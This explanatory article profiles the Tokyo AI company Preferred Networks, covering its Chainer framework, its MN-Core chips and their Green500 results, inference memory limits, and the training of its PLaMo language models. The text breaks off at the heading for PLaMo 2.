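# Preferred Networks: the Tokyo company behind Chainer, the MN-Core chips and the PLaMo language models

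## The company and its first product, the Chainer framework

Preferred Networks, Inc. (PFN) is a private artificial intelligence company in Tokyo. Toru Nishikawa and Daisuke Okanohara founded it in March 2014. PFN designs its own AI processors, the MN-Core series, runs computers that use them, and trains its own language models, called PLaMo, while most AI companies buy at least one of these from another company. It sells AI products to customers in manufacturing, materials, life sciences, retail and the public sector.

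PFN is small for such a programme, with about 450 employees according to a factsheet updated in July 2026 (Preferred Networks, 2026), compared with about 350 in September 2025 (Preferred Networks, 2025). It has three main subsidiaries: Preferred Robotics, Preferred Computing Infrastructure, and Matlantis Corporation, which sells software for simulating atoms in the search for new materials. It also took a 49% stake in GMO Preferred Security, a joint venture announced in March 2026 to offer a secure, Japanese-built AI environment (Preferred Networks, 2026).

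Nishikawa and Okanohara argue in *Co-Founders' Message* that PFN benefits from developing applications, models and chips itself. They say that work on applications and models helps the company anticipate what future computers will have to do and so design better chips, while knowing where the chips are heading helps it plan its models. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish that a company of PFN's size can keep up with much larger rivals in all three areas at once. PFN first faced that problem in software, with Chainer.

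A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a prediction of whether the photograph shows a person. Deep learning uses networks with many layers, each working on the results of the one before. In training, a program feeds the network examples, measures how wrong its outputs are with a single number called the loss, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. The direction of each adjustment comes from the gradient, which gives how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Inference is running the trained network, with its parameters fixed, to get answers. A deep learning framework is software for writing networks that also calculates their gradients.

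### From a search engine to factory robots

Nishikawa and Okanohara started their first company, Preferred Infrastructure, in 2006, as graduate students at the University of Tokyo. It made search engines and other language software but trailed Google and Microsoft, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *A Start-up’s Evolution from AI Lab to AI Business*. When deep learning began to take off in the early 2010s, the founders saw a chance to combine it with Japan's strength in making machines, and they spun off Preferred Networks to do so.

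PFN's early work was joint research with manufacturers. With Fanuc, which makes industrial robots, it built a system for bin-picking, which means lifting parts out of a heap and moving them elsewhere. The robot learned from its own failed attempts, and in one demonstration it reached a 90 percent success rate after eight hours. In January 2016, PFN and Toyota showed six toy Priuses at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas that learned to get around an obstacle course in two hours. These systems were demonstrations and were still some way from being products. At the time of INSEAD's case study, almost 90 percent of the company's 200-odd employees were researchers and engineers, and INSEAD Knowledge described it as closer to a laboratory than to a conventional business.

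Nishikawa was chief executive until 26 November 2025, when he became chairman and Okanohara, until then chief technology officer, succeeded him. Preferred Networks' *Notice Regarding Title Changes* (2025) gives faster development, stronger execution and better governance as the reasons.

### Owners, money and a planned listing

PFN's partners are often also its shareholders. The July 2026 factsheet lists shareholders, without their stakes, including Toyota, Fanuc, Hitachi, NTT, Mitsubishi Corporation, Mitsui & Co., Shin-Etsu Chemical and Chugai Pharmaceutical, along with several banks, a publisher and an animation studio. Toyota's known contributions are ¥1 billion in 2015 and a further ¥10.5 billion in 2017, according to NBC San Diego, which carried a CNBC interview with the founders. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries signed a capital and business alliance with PFN on 31 August 2026, as PFN announced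 in *三菱重工とPFN、資本業務提携契約を締結* (2026).

Public figures on the company's earnings are sparse and old. In the year to January 2021 it had revenue of ¥8.49 billion, an operating loss of ¥1.01 billion and a net loss of ¥1.22 billion. It could afford the loss because it had ¥17.2 billion of equity. These accounts predate its language models, so they are a poor guide to what PFN earns or spends in 2026. In 2019 a Nikkei survey valued the company at ¥351.5 billion (about $3.24 billion), the highest among 181 Japanese start-ups, according to Synced's *Japanese Unicorn Preferred Networks Migrates Its DL Platform to PyTorch* (2019). That is around forty times its revenue in the year to January 2021, so the estimate rested almost entirely on expectations.

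The founders have long tied a stock market listing to chips. In the CNBC interview, from when Nishikawa was still chief executive, Okanohara expected PFN to need "huge funds" when it took its semiconductors to the world, and thought it might list in three to five years. By September 2026 the company was preparing to list because, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Preferred Networks eyes an IPO*, the expensive part of producing an AI chip is now manufacturing it in volume rather than designing it. Naoto Ono, PFN's chief operating officer since November 2025, had played a major role in the listing of the online marketplace Mercari.

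### How Chainer worked

PFN released Chainer, its first widely known product, as open-source software in June 2015. Seiya Tokui, the engineer who started it, committed the first code on 12 April that year. In *Looking Back on Chainer*, Tokui, writing as beam2d (2019), recalled having had "no particular motive". Google's TensorFlow framework and Facebook's PyTorch were not yet available.

Most frameworks of the time used an approach that *Chainer* (Tokui, Okuta and colleagues, 2019) calls define-and-run. The programmer first described the whole network, and the framework turned that description into a computational graph, which records every operation and how the operations connect. Data then flowed through the graph. This approach suits a network that does the same thing to every input, as most image classifiers do. Because the framework has the entire graph before running it, it can also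 rearrange the graph to save time and memory.

Define-and-run suits language much less well. A network might read a sentence one word at a time and update its memory after each word. A twelve-word sentence then takes twelve updates, so the network's depth depends on the sentence's length. In ordinary Python this is a short loop. In a define-and-run framework the graph had to exist before the sentence arrived, so the programmer had to express the loop through special operators inside the graph, such as TensorFlow's Switch and Merge. Mistakes were also hard to find, because an ordinary debugger could not inspect the finished graph.

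Chainer dropped the first phase. The programmer wrote the calculation as normal Python, and Chainer recorded the graph while the calculation ran, hence "define-by-run". A simplified network might have one parameter to train, *u*, and a memory consisting of a single number, *h*, which starts at 0. For each word, represented by a number *x*, the network replaces *h* with *u* × *h* + *x*. Real networks use long lists of numbers and add a nonlinear function at each step, but Chainer recorded their calculations in the same way.

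1. **Running forwards.** Let *u* be 0.5 and the three words be 1, 2 and 3. The loop runs three times and the memory becomes 1, then 2.5, then 4.25. Chainer computes these values immediately. As it goes, it creates a node for each value and a node for each operation, and every operation's node keeps a reference to the inputs it used.
2. **Measuring the error.** Suppose the right answer was 4. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient with respect to the final memory is the error itself, 0.25.
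3. **Running backwards.** Chainer now follows the references from the loss towards the start. At the third word, *u* multiplied a memory of 2.5, which contributes 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625 to the gradient for *u*. Going back through that multiplication scales the 0.25 by *u*, leaving 0.125. At the second word *u* multiplied 1, which contributes another 0.125. At the first word it multiplied 0 and contributes nothing. The total is 0.75.
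4. **Updating.** The training program moves *u* a small step against the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, *u* falls from 0.5 to 0.425, and the same sentence now gives about 4.03, much closer to 4.

Chainer builds a new graph for the next sentence, of whatever length it needs. The recorded graph contains only the steps for the backward calculation, and the forward calculation exists only in the Python program. Loops and conditions therefore needed no special treatment, and a programmer could stop the program halfway with a normal debugger and look at the numbers. Tokui's Nvidia conference talk, *The Frontier of Define-by-Run Deep Learning Frameworks* (2019), fitted a two-layer example on a single slide, with a few lines of plain Python for the forward calculation, one command to run backwards and one line to update each weight.

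Recording everything uses memory, and much of the engineering went into reducing that use. Each operation specified which values it would need for the backward pass, and Chainer discarded the rest. The gradient of tanh, for example, can be computed from its output alone, so there is no need to keep its input. Chainer also released each operation's node as soon as the backward pass had used it. Improving speed was harder, because a framework that receives operations one by one cannot plan ahead as a define-and-run system can. PyTorch's developers thought Chainer sacrificed performance for flexibility.

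Tokui and colleagues credit an earlier library, Autograd, with building the backward graph in the same way. But Autograd was not designed for deep learning and did not run on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most deep learning. It therefore seems fair to call Chainer the first deep learning framework to use define-by-run.

Chainer at first used an existing library, PyCUDA, to run on GPUs, but PyCUDA lacked too many of the functions that deep learning needed, so the team wrote its own library, CuPy. CuPy copies the commands of NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, and runs them on Nvidia GPUs. In most cases, a scientist can replace NumPy with CuPy and change very little code. PFN separated CuPy from Chainer in June 2017, and projects unrelated to Chainer adopted it, including the language-processing library spaCy.

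### ImageNet in fifteen minutes

In November 2017 PFN used Chainer in a public speed test, training ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with 90 passes through ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million labelled training photographs. Earlier that year, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues had done this at Facebook in one hour with 256 GPUs (*Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, 2017). PFN's Akiba, Suzuki and Fukuda did it in 15 minutes with 1,024 GPUs on the company's own cluster, MN-1 (*Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, 2017).

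Each GPU held a copy of the network and computed gradients for 32 photographs. The GPUs then averaged their gradients and all made the same update, so each update drew on a "minibatch" of 32,768 photographs. Such large batches leave few updates, roughly 3,500 in the whole run, compared with about 450,000 for a batch of 256. Each step therefore has to be much bigger, and big steps are risky at the beginning, when the network is untrained. Akiba and colleagues started with RMSprop, a method that adjusts the step for each parameter according to the recent size of its gradients. They moved gradually to the ordinary method over the first dozen or so passes through the data, because a sudden switch damaged the final result. They also made the early steps smaller than Facebook's recipe prescribed, and kept them small for longer.

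Over five runs the average time was 897.9 seconds, and the trained network classified 74.9% of the validation photographs correctly. Facebook's slower run had reached 76.3%, which was 1.4 percentage points higher. Both teams used the same model of GPU for about 256 GPU-hours, so PFN had spread the same amount of work over four times as many chips with almost no extra waste. This is difficult, and it answered some of the doubts about whether a flexible Python framework could work at scale. Still, the result owed a good deal to PFN's cluster and Nvidia's communication software as well as to Chainer. Another team beat the record in July 2018 with a reported time of four minutes, and *Yet Another Accelerated SGD* (2019) reported 74.7 seconds the following March.

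### The move to PyTorch

On 5 December 2019 PFN released version 7 of Chainer, put the framework into maintenance and began moving its own research to PyTorch. Preferred Networks (2019) explained that frameworks had matured and that having its own no longer gave it a competitive edge. PyTorch had a large community of contributors, and new research tended to appear in it first. PyTorch (2019) reported that, among papers citing a framework at that year's NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, nearly 70% cited PyTorch. Toyota was PFN's most important partner, and Gill Pratt, the head of the Toyota Research Institute, welcomed the decision and mentioned that the institute had been using PyTorch for some time.

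Tokui, who had proposed the move, wrote as beam2d that it was "vexing" to watch PyTorch and TensorFlow take the users after adding features that Chainer had offered first. But the frameworks were all converging on one design, in which the programmer writes define-by-run code and a compiler turns it into an optimised graph, and PFN's unfinished projects were moving toward that design too. Tokui thought small groups like Chainer's had almost fulfilled their role.

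PyTorch's developers called Chainer "one of the inspirations" for their initial design, which is probably accurate. Chainer influenced PyTorch's use of define-by-run. It may also have influenced the way programmers build a model from reusable objects that hold their own parameters, a style that Tokui and colleagues say Chainer introduced in 2015. TensorFlow also adopted define-by-run, making it the default from version 2.0.

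PFN was right about Chainer's design but still lost its users. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the company had released its frameworks hoping they would become industry standards. Chainer's approach did become a standard, but in other companies' software. Anyone could read its code and copy the approach, and once Facebook offered the same convenience with better speed and many more contributors, researchers had little reason to stay. A company of a few hundred people probably could have done little about this, and Tokui, looking back, was not sure about choosing differently given a second chance.

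Chainer's last maintenance release was in January 2022, but some related projects outlived it. In 2019, PFN promised to keep developing CuPy "as actively as ever", and made the same promise for Optuna, a tool that automatically chooses settings that training does not adjust, such as the step size. Neither project depended on researchers choosing Chainer. By May 2020, when Preferred Networks (2020) released a library that brought several popular Chainer functions to PyTorch, Optuna had joined PyTorch's official collection of companion tools. PFN also promised to make PyTorch run on MN-Core, the processor it was then developing, so that researchers could try the chip without learning a new framework.

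## The MN-Core chips and the computers built on them

PFN began designing its own processor in 2016, a year after it released Chainer. It says AI's need for computing power is growing far faster than supercomputers are improving. Most companies short of computing power buy more GPUs, but PFN thought a specialised chip could do more with each watt. A general-purpose processor uses much of its silicon to work out, while a program runs, which instruction comes next and where to find the data for it. A neural network rarely needs this, because once its designers have settled its structure, it is a known sequence of standard operations, mostly multiplications of matrices (large tables of numbers). Software can therefore plan the whole calculation beforehand and leave the chip to do the arithmetic.

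PFN developed the chip, MN-Core, with Kobe University and with support from the national research institute RIKEN.

### One instruction for the whole chip

A GPU also has thousands of arithmetic units, but it divides them into groups that follow separate streams of instructions. Schedulers on the chip switch a group to other work while it waits for data, and caches keep copies of recently used data for reuse. MN-Core leaves these jobs to software. All its arithmetic units carry out the same instruction at the same time, each on its own data, which is called SIMD (single instruction, multiple data). The design has no conditional branches, according to Preferred Networks' *AI Chips*, so a program cannot have some units run one set of instructions while the rest run another.

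Each basic block of the chip contains four small processors and one matrix-multiplication unit. Sixteen blocks form a group, and eight groups form a larger group. When the chip has to multiply a matrix of weights by the input to a network layer, the compiler, the software that translates a program into the chip's instructions, first divides the matrix and assigns each block a piece to hold in its own memory. During the run, the chip copies the input to the blocks, every block multiplies its piece, and the chip adds up the partial results as they travel back through the groups. The compiler sets the timing of each transfer in advance. Preferred Networks argues in its white paper on the second-generation chip that running every unit in step avoids the delays that occur on other accelerators when some units finish before others.

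This saves energy, because scheduling and caching circuits draw power without doing any of the network's arithmetic, and it leaves more room for arithmetic units. But the compiler has to be very good, because a badly timed data transfer holds up the whole chip, whereas a GPU can switch to other work during the delay. PFN announced its deep learning compiler only in 2021, about a year after its first MN-Core computer started running.

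The chip is also less flexible. MN-Core works best when the compiler has the complete graph before the calculation starts, so PFN has partly gone back to the define-and-run approach that Chainer rejected. Researchers can still write ordinary code in the PyTorch or JAX frameworks, but the compiler must get a graph from it. If the next step depends on the data, the software has to prepare for each possibility or calculate both outcomes and discard one. Large language models suit this design fairly well, since most of them repeat the same layers for every token (a word or piece of a word).

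### MN-Core and MN-Core 2

The first MN-Core has four pieces of silicon in one package. MN-Core 2, which started operating in 2023, is a single piece of 550 square millimetres with 22 billion transistors. TSMC of Taiwan made both. The figures below come mainly from *MN-Core HPCSDKのご紹介* (2026), Preferred Networks' slides for programmers. A TFlops is a trillion calculations per second and a GFlops is a billion. Most AI work can use 16-bit numbers, while much scientific computing needs the greater precision of 64 bits.

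| | MN-Core | MN-Core 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In operation since | 2020 | 2023 |
| Manufacturing process | 12 nm | 7 nm |
| Blocks | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Clock rate | 500 MHz | 750 MHz |
| Power | 500 W | 322 W |
| Peak speed, 16-bit | 524 TFlops | 393 TFlops |
| Peak speed, 64-bit | 32.8 TFlops | 12 TFlops |
| 16-bit speed per watt | 1,000 GFlops | 1,192 GFlops |
| 64-bit speed per watt | 66 GFlops | 37 GFlops |

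The newer chip is slower. It has half as many blocks and runs them one and a half times as fast, which gives three quarters of the speed. Its 16-bit efficiency rose by only 19%, a modest gain for a move from 12 to 7 nanometres, and its 64-bit efficiency fell by more than 40%. ServeTheHome's *Preferred Networks MN-Core 2 for HPC and AI* (2024), a report from the Hot Chips conference, called PFN's comparison of the two "confusing". (It also gave the power as 330 W, which fits the per-watt figures better than 322 W does.)

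In return, MN-Core 2 has more memory bandwidth, so it can move more data between memory and the arithmetic units each second, and it is small enough to pack closely. PFN probably concluded that the first chip's memory could not supply data fast enough to use all of its arithmetic units. MN-Core 2 was the first version that outsiders could buy. Since September 2024 PFN has offered a server with eight of the chips, now listed at ¥20 million, and a desktop machine with one for ¥2 million.

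### MN-3 and the Green500

PFN built its MN-3 supercomputer from first-generation MN-Core chips and started it in May 2020 at a marine research institute in Yokohama. MN-3 became known through the Green500, a list published every June and November that ranks supercomputers by calculations per second per watt. The ranking uses the High-Performance Linpack test, in which a computer solves a very large set of simultaneous linear equations with 64-bit numbers.

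| Edition | MN-3's rank | Billion calculations per second per watt |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1 | 21.11 |
| November 2020 | 2 | 26.04 |
| June 2021 | 1 | 29.70 |
| November 2021 | 1 | 39.38 |
| June 2022 | 6 | 40.90 |
| November 2022 | 9 | 40.90 |

Preferred Networks (2020) announced that the first result beat a two-year-old record by 15%. MN-3 then nearly doubled its efficiency with the same model of chip. In June 2020 it reached 1.62 quadrillion calculations per second with 160 chips, about 41% of its theoretical peak. By November 2021 it reached 2.18 quadrillion with 128. Preferred Networks (2020) credited better software for handling commands and moving data between memories. Preferred Networks' *PFN’s MN-3 Tops Green500 List of World’s Most Energy-Efficient Supercomputers* (2021) also cited changes to the computer as a whole. The early software evidently left much of the chip's ability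 unused, which is the risk of a design that depends so heavily on software.

The third win is the best evidence for the architecture. In TOP500's *November 2021* (2021) list, the other nine systems in the top ten all used Nvidia's A100, which TSMC made on a newer 7-nanometre process, and MN-3 beat the best of them by 16%. Seven months later, MN-3 lost the lead to a small test system for the American supercomputer Frontier, which used AMD chips and reached 62.68 in TOP500's *June 2022* (2022) list. The table in that list ranks MN-3 sixth, although the text ranks it fifth. MN-3 slipped to ninth in TOP500's *November 2022* (2022) list without improving its score. According to Günsch, in *Green500*, the leader in November 2026 is KAIROS, a French system with Nvidia chips, at 73.28, which is 79% above MN-3's best figure, though on much newer hardware.

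These rankings are a poor guide to performance on AI work. Linpack consists almost entirely of multiplying large matrices in a predictable order, which is what MN-Core does best. It also uses 64-bit numbers, which most AI work doesn't need, and hardly tests how well a chip handles irregular programs or calculations that spend most of their time fetching data. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) commentary points out that small systems also have a slight advantage, because efficiency tends to fall as a computer grows. MN-3 drew about 55 kilowatts in its third win, while the full Frontier machine drew about 21,000 in 2022. PFN seems to have stopped designing for this test, since even MN-Core 2's theoretical peak 64-bit efficiency at rated power is lower than MN-3's measured efficiency.

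PFN says that on its own AI work, the first MN-Core was ten times as fast as GPUs at reconstructing 3D models from photographs, seven times as fast at tuning an image-recognition model for a household robot, and over five times as fast at simulating atoms with Matlantis, its materials software. But it does not name the GPUs, and all three programs belong to PFN's own products, so its engineers could tune them for the chip. For MN-Core 2, the published advantage in Matlantis is narrower and applies to simulations with few atoms. These results make it plausible that MN-Core is very good at some jobs, but they don't show how well it would run an outside customer's program.

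### Why memory limits inference

A language model produces text one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read essentially all of the model's parameters from memory. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes 16 gigabytes (GB). If the memory delivers 1 terabyte (1,000 GB) per second, the processor can read the model about 62 times a second, which limits one user to about 62 tokens a second. Ten times the bandwidth would raise that limit to about 620.

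Faster arithmetic would not help. Each of the model's 8 billion parameters needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, or 16 billion calculations in all. MN-Core 2 could do that more than 24,000 times a second at its peak speed. With 1 terabyte per second of memory bandwidth, a chip that fast would spend over 99% of its time waiting for data.

Training rarely has this problem, because the processor handles many examples together and uses each parameter for all of them after reading it once. Companies that run models for the public similarly process many users' requests in a batch. A GPU with 1 terabyte per second of bandwidth can then produce far more than 62 tokens a second in total, although no single user gets an answer any faster. Bandwidth is therefore most useful where each user needs fast answers, or where there are too few users to fill a batch, as on a company's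 own premises. Preferred Networks' *PFN Begins Development of Generative AI Processor MN-Core L1000* (2024) mentions on-premises use as one of the chip's purposes.

Batching also helps less with long conversations. A model stores intermediate results for the text so far in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. Each user has a separate cache that grows with the conversation, and the processor has to read that as well.

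### Stacking memory on the processor

High-end GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Data enters through connections along the processor's edges, where space is limited. PFN's L series, the MN-Core branch for inference, puts the memory directly on top of the processor. Connections can then cover the whole face of the chip, which leaves room for many more of them, and data travels a much shorter distance, which saves energy.

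PFN acknowledges that heat is a difficulty. The processor warms the memory above it, and the memory makes the processor harder to cool. DRAM, the type of memory PFN uses, stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away faster when hot, so the chip has to refresh it more often. PFN expects MN-Core's low power consumption to keep the heat manageable. That is a reasonable hope, but the Green500 results can't confirm it because MN-3's chips had no memory stacked on them.

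Capacity is limited too. A designer can place more HBM around a GPU, but the area above a processor is fixed, and adding layers makes cooling harder. Some rival chips rely on SRAM, which is faster but takes up much more silicon per bit. PFN chose DRAM because it is cheaper and holds more.

The L1000, the first chip in the series, should have 128 GB of memory and more than 40 terabytes per second of bandwidth, according to provisional PFN estimates reported in 日本時事新聞's *PFN、米MangoBoostとAI推論で基本合意* (2026). PFN says one unit will run a model of around 100 billion parameters with long texts. Such a model would need 200 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, too much to fit. At 1 byte it would take 100 GB, leaving 28 GB for the KV cache and everything else, and the bandwidth would allow up to 400 tokens a second for one user. PFN's claim therefore depends on compressing the model, which is common but can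 reduce accuracy.

PFN announced the L1000 in November 2024 for release in 2026, and has since delayed it to 2027. It expects the chip to be up to ten times as fast as GPUs and other processors, but it first made that comparison in 2024, and by 2027 the L1000 will compete with newer GPUs. At the SC26 supercomputing conference in November 2026, PFN was still showing models and mock-ups.

### The L2000 follows the L1000

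On 16 November 2026, the South Korean chip design company SEMIFIVE (2026) announced that it was developing the L2000 series with PFN. The L2000 succeeds the L1000 but does not replace it. PFN's slides from March 2026 already showed plans for both as inference chips, and for a separate third-generation chip for AI and scientific computing.

PFN and SEMIFIVE, its partner for design and volume production, plan to finish the L2000's design and hand it over for manufacturing between January and March 2027. The product is due in 2028, with at least twice the L1000's bandwidth. Samsung's foundry business in South Korea will provide the technology for making the processor layer, as 日本時事新聞 reported.

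In February 2024 KED Global (2024) reported that PFN, a TSMC customer since 2016, had given Samsung its first order for AI chips on a 2-nanometre process. Samsung later confirmed the order in a statement carried by TechPowerUp. The order may be for the L2000, but 日本時事新聞 gives no process size for that chip. It connects Samsung only with the L2000, so it would be wrong to assume that Samsung will also make the L1000.

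The two schedules are so close that PFN will have to settle the L2000's design before it has learned much from L1000 customers. Any mistake in the stacking or cooling that shows up only in daily use could end up in both chips.

### Who pays and who uses the chips

Public money supports much of this work. Japan's defence procurement agency is funding the L2000 from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2028 through its programme for security-related research. On 21 October 2026 NEDO, the public agency that distributes much of the industry ministry's technology funding, selected a five-year project by PFN and the American chip company Tenstorrent. The announcement, Preferred Networks' *PFN and Tenstorrent Selected for NEDO Project* (2026), does not give the amount of funding.

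The NEDO project is developing a later generation of hardware for both training and inference. Its processors will consist of chiplets, small chips that work together in one package. PFN will develop the AI chiplets, with memory stacked on top. Tenstorrent will develop the general-purpose chiplets, which will support "confidential computing", a way of protecting data even while a program is using it. The two companies will also work together on optical connections, which carry data as light. Electrical links lose more energy as distance and speed increase, which matters when a model is too large for one processor and the chips have to exchange results constantly. The University of Tokyo, Kobe University and other institutions will develop scientific and robotics applications as subcontractors.

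PFN also gets private funding. According to a headline on its news page, the Japanese financial group SBI Holdings agreed on a capital and business alliance with PFN for next-generation AI chips. The planned stock market listing should raise more money.

So far PFN and its subsidiaries are the most visible users. PFN ran MN-3 for its own research, has trained part of its PLaMo language model on MN-Core 2, and announced in September 2026 that it would use the same chip for Matlantis by the end of the year. 日本時事新聞 reported that the chip runs crystal calculations on battery materials up to four times as fast as a GPU. Outside customers can rent MN-Core 2 through the Preferred Computing Platform (PFCP), a cloud service that PFN opened in 2024, so they can find out whether their programs run well on the chip without buying a server.

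PFN also has a computing subsidiary, Preferred Computing Infrastructure. In September 2025, PFN itself began testing liquid-cooled, densely packed AI servers with the network company IIJ and the research university JAIST, according to a PFN announcement. Liquid cooling will matter more if PFN puts many stacked chips into one data centre.

The L1000 is the product PFN most clearly intends for other companies, which will want to use it beside the GPUs they already own. On 18 November 2026 PFN announced an agreement to test that combination with MangoBoost, an American maker of data centre equipment. The companies will study how to divide inference between L-series chips and GPUs, how to move KV caches between devices or into storage, and how to connect PFN's chip to MangoBoost's inference software. A sensible division might have a GPU process the user's prompt, many tokens at a time, and then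 pass the KV cache to an L1000 to generate the answer. This would help only if the cache can cross the network quickly enough. The tests will begin in simulation and move to real hardware once L1000 samples exist. The agreement is a memorandum of understanding and does not commit anyone to buying chips.

### How independent the chips are

日本時事新聞 calls PFN's inference chip *kokusan*, or domestic. The label is fair for the design, since PFN and Kobe University developed the architecture and PFN writes the compiler. This control lets PFN change the chip to suit its own models, and it could move manufacturing from TSMC to Samsung for its next design.

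PFN does not manufacture its own chips. TSMC made both chips now in use, and the L2000 depends on two South Korean companies. MN-3 also contained Intel processors, and the American server maker Supermicro (2020) presented MN-3's first Green500 win as the result of a collaboration with PFN. Because PFN has relied on foreign factories from the start, Hsiao's description of the company as preparing to abandon "a decade of engineering independence" seems overstated, though PFN does now share more of the design work. Tenstorrent, its partner in the NEDO project, also sells its own AI processors.

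PFN, too, still relies on GPUs. MN-Core 2 handled only part of PLaMo's training, the L series is only for inference, and the MangoBoost tests are based on the assumption that customers will keep their GPUs. A Japanese company could not yet avoid Nvidia altogether by using PFN's products. Noetra, which the industry ministry chose in 2026 to build a national AI model, is buying Nvidia chips.

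## The PLaMo language models

PFN relies on other companies' factories and GPUs for computing, but it trains its language models without building on anyone else's models. The PLaMo family began in September 2023 with the 13-billion-parameter PLaMo-13B. Three years later, it includes a general model, a translator small enough to run on a phone and a model for financial institutions.

### What "from scratch" means

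A language model's parameters start as random numbers. In pre-training, which takes most of the computing, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. A company that trains from scratch does all of this itself and chooses the text, the structure of the network and the tokenizer, which is the software that cuts text into tokens.

It is much cheaper to download a model another company has already pre-trained, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, and continue its training on Japanese text than to pre-train a new one. Researchers in Tokyo made the Swallow models from Llama this way, and the Japanese company ABEJA did the same with Qwen. The new model keeps much of what the original learned from English or Chinese.

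Preferred Networks' *Generative AI foundation models* says PFN took the costlier route because most models come from outside Japan and are not optimised for Japanese language, culture or business practices. This only partly justifies the choice, since further training of an existing model can fix some of this. But PFN also owns the weights outright, knows what text went into them and can change the network's design, which adaptation can't provide.

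### Releases and licences

After PLaMo-13B, the main releases were:

- **2024:** PLaMo-100B, with 100 billion parameters. PFN published the weights of the base model.
- **December 2024:** PLaMo Prime, the first flagship commercial model, which customers use through a paid online service (Preferred Networks' *PFN Launches Flagship Japan-Made Large Language Model PLaMo Prime* (2024)).
- **May 2025:** PLaMo Translate, with 8 billion parameters, free to download for individuals and small companies (Preferred Networks' *PFN Launches PLaMo Translate Large Language Model Specialized for Japanese Text Translation* (2025)).
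- **2025:** PLaMo 2, with 8 and 31 billion parameters. In October came PLaMo 2.1 Prime, which can choose databases and other tools to suit a user's request (Preferred Networks' *PFN Launches PLaMo 2.1 Prime with Enhanced AI Agent Functionality* (2025)).
- **2026:** PLaMo 3, including open-weight base models, and in June PLaMo 3.0 Prime.
- **November 2026:** open weights for PLaMo 3 Translate, in four sizes from 0.8 to 31 billion parameters, and for PLaMo 3.0 Fin, with 8 billion.

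The open PLaMo 3 models come under the PLaMo Community License, which Preferred Networks' *PLaMo 3 NICT 2604 31B Base* reproduces in full. Private and academic use is free, but commercial use is free only for registered users whose annual revenue, or that of an affiliated company, is at most ¥1 billion. Larger companies must buy a licence. Anyone who builds a new model from PLaMo must put "PLaMo" in its name, and the same terms cover any model trained on PLaMo's output. These terms are much stricter than the Apache 2.0 licence that Rakuten chose for its far larger Rakuten AI 3.0, according to codenote's *Local LLM Development by Japanese Companies*.

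### PLaMo-100B

PFN's subsidiary Preferred Elements began pre-training PLaMo-100B in February 2024. The project had public support from GENIAC (Generative AI Accelerator Challenge), a programme of the industry ministry METI and NEDO to strengthen Japan's ability to develop such models. NEDO also subsidised the second-generation translator, according to Preferred Networks' *PLaMo Translation Model*. Shuji Suzuki, one of the engineers behind the 15-minute ImageNet run, leads PLaMo's pre-training, according to a GENIAC profile.

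The model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, according to *PLaMo-100B* (Abe, Chubachi and colleagues, 2024). About 35% were Japanese, and the rest were English or program code. Japanese made up 30% of the first 1.5 trillion tokens and half of the last 0.5 trillion. Public datasets did not contain enough good Japanese text, so the team built its own dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It took the Japanese pages from 20 snapshots, filtered out poor ones and removed near-duplicates, which left about 460 billion tokens.

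Training a large model can become unstable, with the loss suddenly jumping and sometimes never recovering. One of the team's two precautions was QK normalization, which applies to attention, the part of the network that lets each token draw on earlier ones. For every token, the network computes a query and a key, both lists of numbers. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If queries and keys grow during training, the scores can become so large that one token's share is close to 1, and learning becomes erratic. QK normalization rescales the queries and keys before they are multiplied to keep the scores within a limited range.

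The other precaution, z-loss, applies to the last layer. This layer gives every token in the vocabulary a number *x*, and the token's probability is e^*x* divided by *Z*, the sum of e^*x* over the vocabulary. Adding 100 to every *x* changes none of the probabilities, so ordinary training doesn't stop the numbers from drifting upwards together until the computer can't represent them accurately. Z-loss adds a penalty based on (log *Z*)². With a vocabulary of two tokens and values of 1 and 2, (log *Z*)² is about 5.4. With values of 101 and 102, the probabilities are the same, but (log *Z*)² is about 10,468.

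Training stayed stable, but Abe and colleagues could not say whether the precautions helped, because a second run without them would have cost too much. Z-loss was useful for finding faults. The team had computed the last layer with 8-bit numbers to save time, and the model did poorly on tests even though the ordinary loss looked normal. In smaller experiments, the z-loss was far too high, so the team switched that layer to 16-bit numbers.

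Training compute is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter per token, two for the forward calculation and four for the backward one. For PLaMo-100B that gives 6 × 100 billion × 2 trillion, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The team used Nvidia H100 GPUs, each performing about 540 trillion operations a second, 27% of its theoretical peak. At that speed the run needed roughly 620,000 GPU-hours, or 26 days on 1,000 GPUs.

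A model fresh from pre-training only continues text. To make PLaMo answer questions, the team used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers to sample questions. Mathematics interfered with other subjects when the team mixed them, so the team trained the model on mathematics first, in a separate stage. It then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which relies on pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as better. DPO raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and a comparison with the starting model keeps the model from changing too much. The team then had PLaMo write new answers, labelled them and trained it again. Finally, the team merged two of the resulting models by taking a midpoint between their parameters.

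Abe and colleagues reported that the finished model beat the January 2024 version of GPT-4 on two Japanese benchmarks, Jaster and Rakuda. They did not claim this for Japanese MT-Bench, the other Japanese test they named. GENIAC's rules barred developers from using Jaster's training data, which makes the Jaster result more convincing, because a model trained on similar questions can score well without being more capable.

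The result was good in 2024 but is little evidence of how the models compare in 2026. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.1 Sol, which costs $2 per million input tokens, according to AI Watch's *OpenAI、Astra並み性能を5分の1の価格で実現した「GPT-6.1 Sol」をリリース* (2026). The National Institute of Informatics (NII) reported that its LLM-jp-4 models, one of which has only 8 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's older GPT-4o on Japanese MT-Bench.

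### PLaMo 2

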